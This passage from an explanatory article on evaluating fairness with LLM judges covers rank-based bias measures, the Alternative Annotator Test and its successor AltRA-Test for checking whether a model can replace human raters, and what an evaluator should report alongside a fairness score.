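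The usual bias measure, the difference between two groups' average scores, correlated with the allocation gap at only 0.13 for the résumés but at 0.89 for the essays.

Equal average scores can hide an advantage for one group. Suppose four candidates from group A score 9, 9, 9 and 1, and four from group B all score 7. Both averages are 7 because group A's one very low score offsets its three high ones. The usual measure therefore shows no bias, but an employer with two vacancies would hire two people from group A. The résumé scores had a similar long tail of low values, while the essay scores were more symmetrical.

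Cyberey and colleagues recommend the *rank-biserial correlation*. It compares every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other, then subtracts the share of comparisons the first group loses from the share it wins. In the example, group A wins 75 per cent and loses 25 per cent, which gives 0.5. Its correlation with the allocation gap was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. The measure has a built-in advantage because it uses the same ranking from which the simulation selects candidates. Because the selections were simulated and GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés, the study doesn't show how well any measure predicts real hiring.

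Its most practical finding is that the common measures often ranked more biased models as fairer on the résumé task. Every measure used the same model scores, so this error came entirely from how the measures summarised them. An evaluator with perfectly labelled texts could make the same mistake by averaging scores when the decision depends on who ranks first.

### When can a judge replace a rater?

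Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal test of whether a model may take a human annotator's place. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same sample of about 50 to 100 texts.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each text, how well that person and the judge each match the others.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the reverse is true.
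4. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human labels and is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test gives a clear decision and avoids the unequal comparison of measuring a judge against an average but people against individuals. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method.

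Calderon and colleagues assume that no correct labels are available, and prove that the best possible judge for yes-or-no labels is one that always gives the annotators' majority label. A judge that repeats all the majority's mistakes is therefore perfect by this test. Suppose three outsiders label the 100 replies about a religious minority, and all three miss the coded insults in 20 of them but agree on every label. A judge that also misses the insults matches each person on every reply, so it passes. A judge that labels all 100 replies correctly falls short of each person on 20 of them, so its share is 0.8 against the person's 1, and it fails even with the experts' margin of 0.2.

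Passing an agreement test is better evidence of a model's accuracy when the human raters are accurate. The successor test, *AltRA-Test*, replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. In one set of images with known labels, the human raters were right 94 per cent of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

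The choice of raters matters more on harder social judgements. In the chatbot-safety ratings from 104 Americans, four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool. When *AltRA-Test* repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. Because all three were tested against the same ratings, their failures could partly reflect peculiarities of that group's ratings. Human agreement in the whole pool was also only about 0.2, the lowest level at which *AltRA-Test* recommends using the test. Below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can start to pass.

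If the judge passes, an evaluator can say that it is an acceptable substitute for one more member of that panel. To claim that the judge's fairness labels are correct, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the panel's labels are correct.

### What to report

A reader can judge a fairness score much better if the evaluator publishes a few facts alongside it. For the career advice, they might look like this:

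| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Panel | Six careers advisers from two countries, three women and three men, who did not see the judge's labels |
| Label frequencies | On 500 random replies, the panel flagged 10.8% and the judge 12% |
| Agreement by group: women | Both flagged 22, judge only 16, panel only 12, neither 200 |
| Agreement by group: men | Both flagged 16, judge only 6, panel only 4, neither 224 |
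| Error correlation | On the constructed texts, the errors of the judge and a second model correlate at 0.4 |
| Known-answer results | The flagged shares for even-handed, openly insulting and coded texts, by group |

The counts by group are the most useful entry, because a reader can calculate almost everything else from them. Measured against the panel, the judge's sensitivity is 65 per cent for advice to women and 80 per cent for advice to men, and its specificity is 93 and 97 per cent respectively. The panel flagged 13.6 per cent of the advice to women and 8 per cent of the advice to men. With 250 labels per group, the margin of error on that 5.6-point gap is about 5.4 points, so the evidence of a real difference is weak.

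The correlation between two judges' errors matters when an evaluator cites the second judge's agreement as support for a score, and evaluators can measure it only on texts with known answers. Knowing that the judges come from different developers is a poor substitute for that measurement. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent.

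Fiedler adds that a report should say whether the score is raw or corrected, whether the compared models share one set of error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval covers. If the checks fail, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. An evaluator with too few labels to correct each group separately could still report that the judge flagged more of the advice to women, without concluding that the chatbot treats women less fairly.
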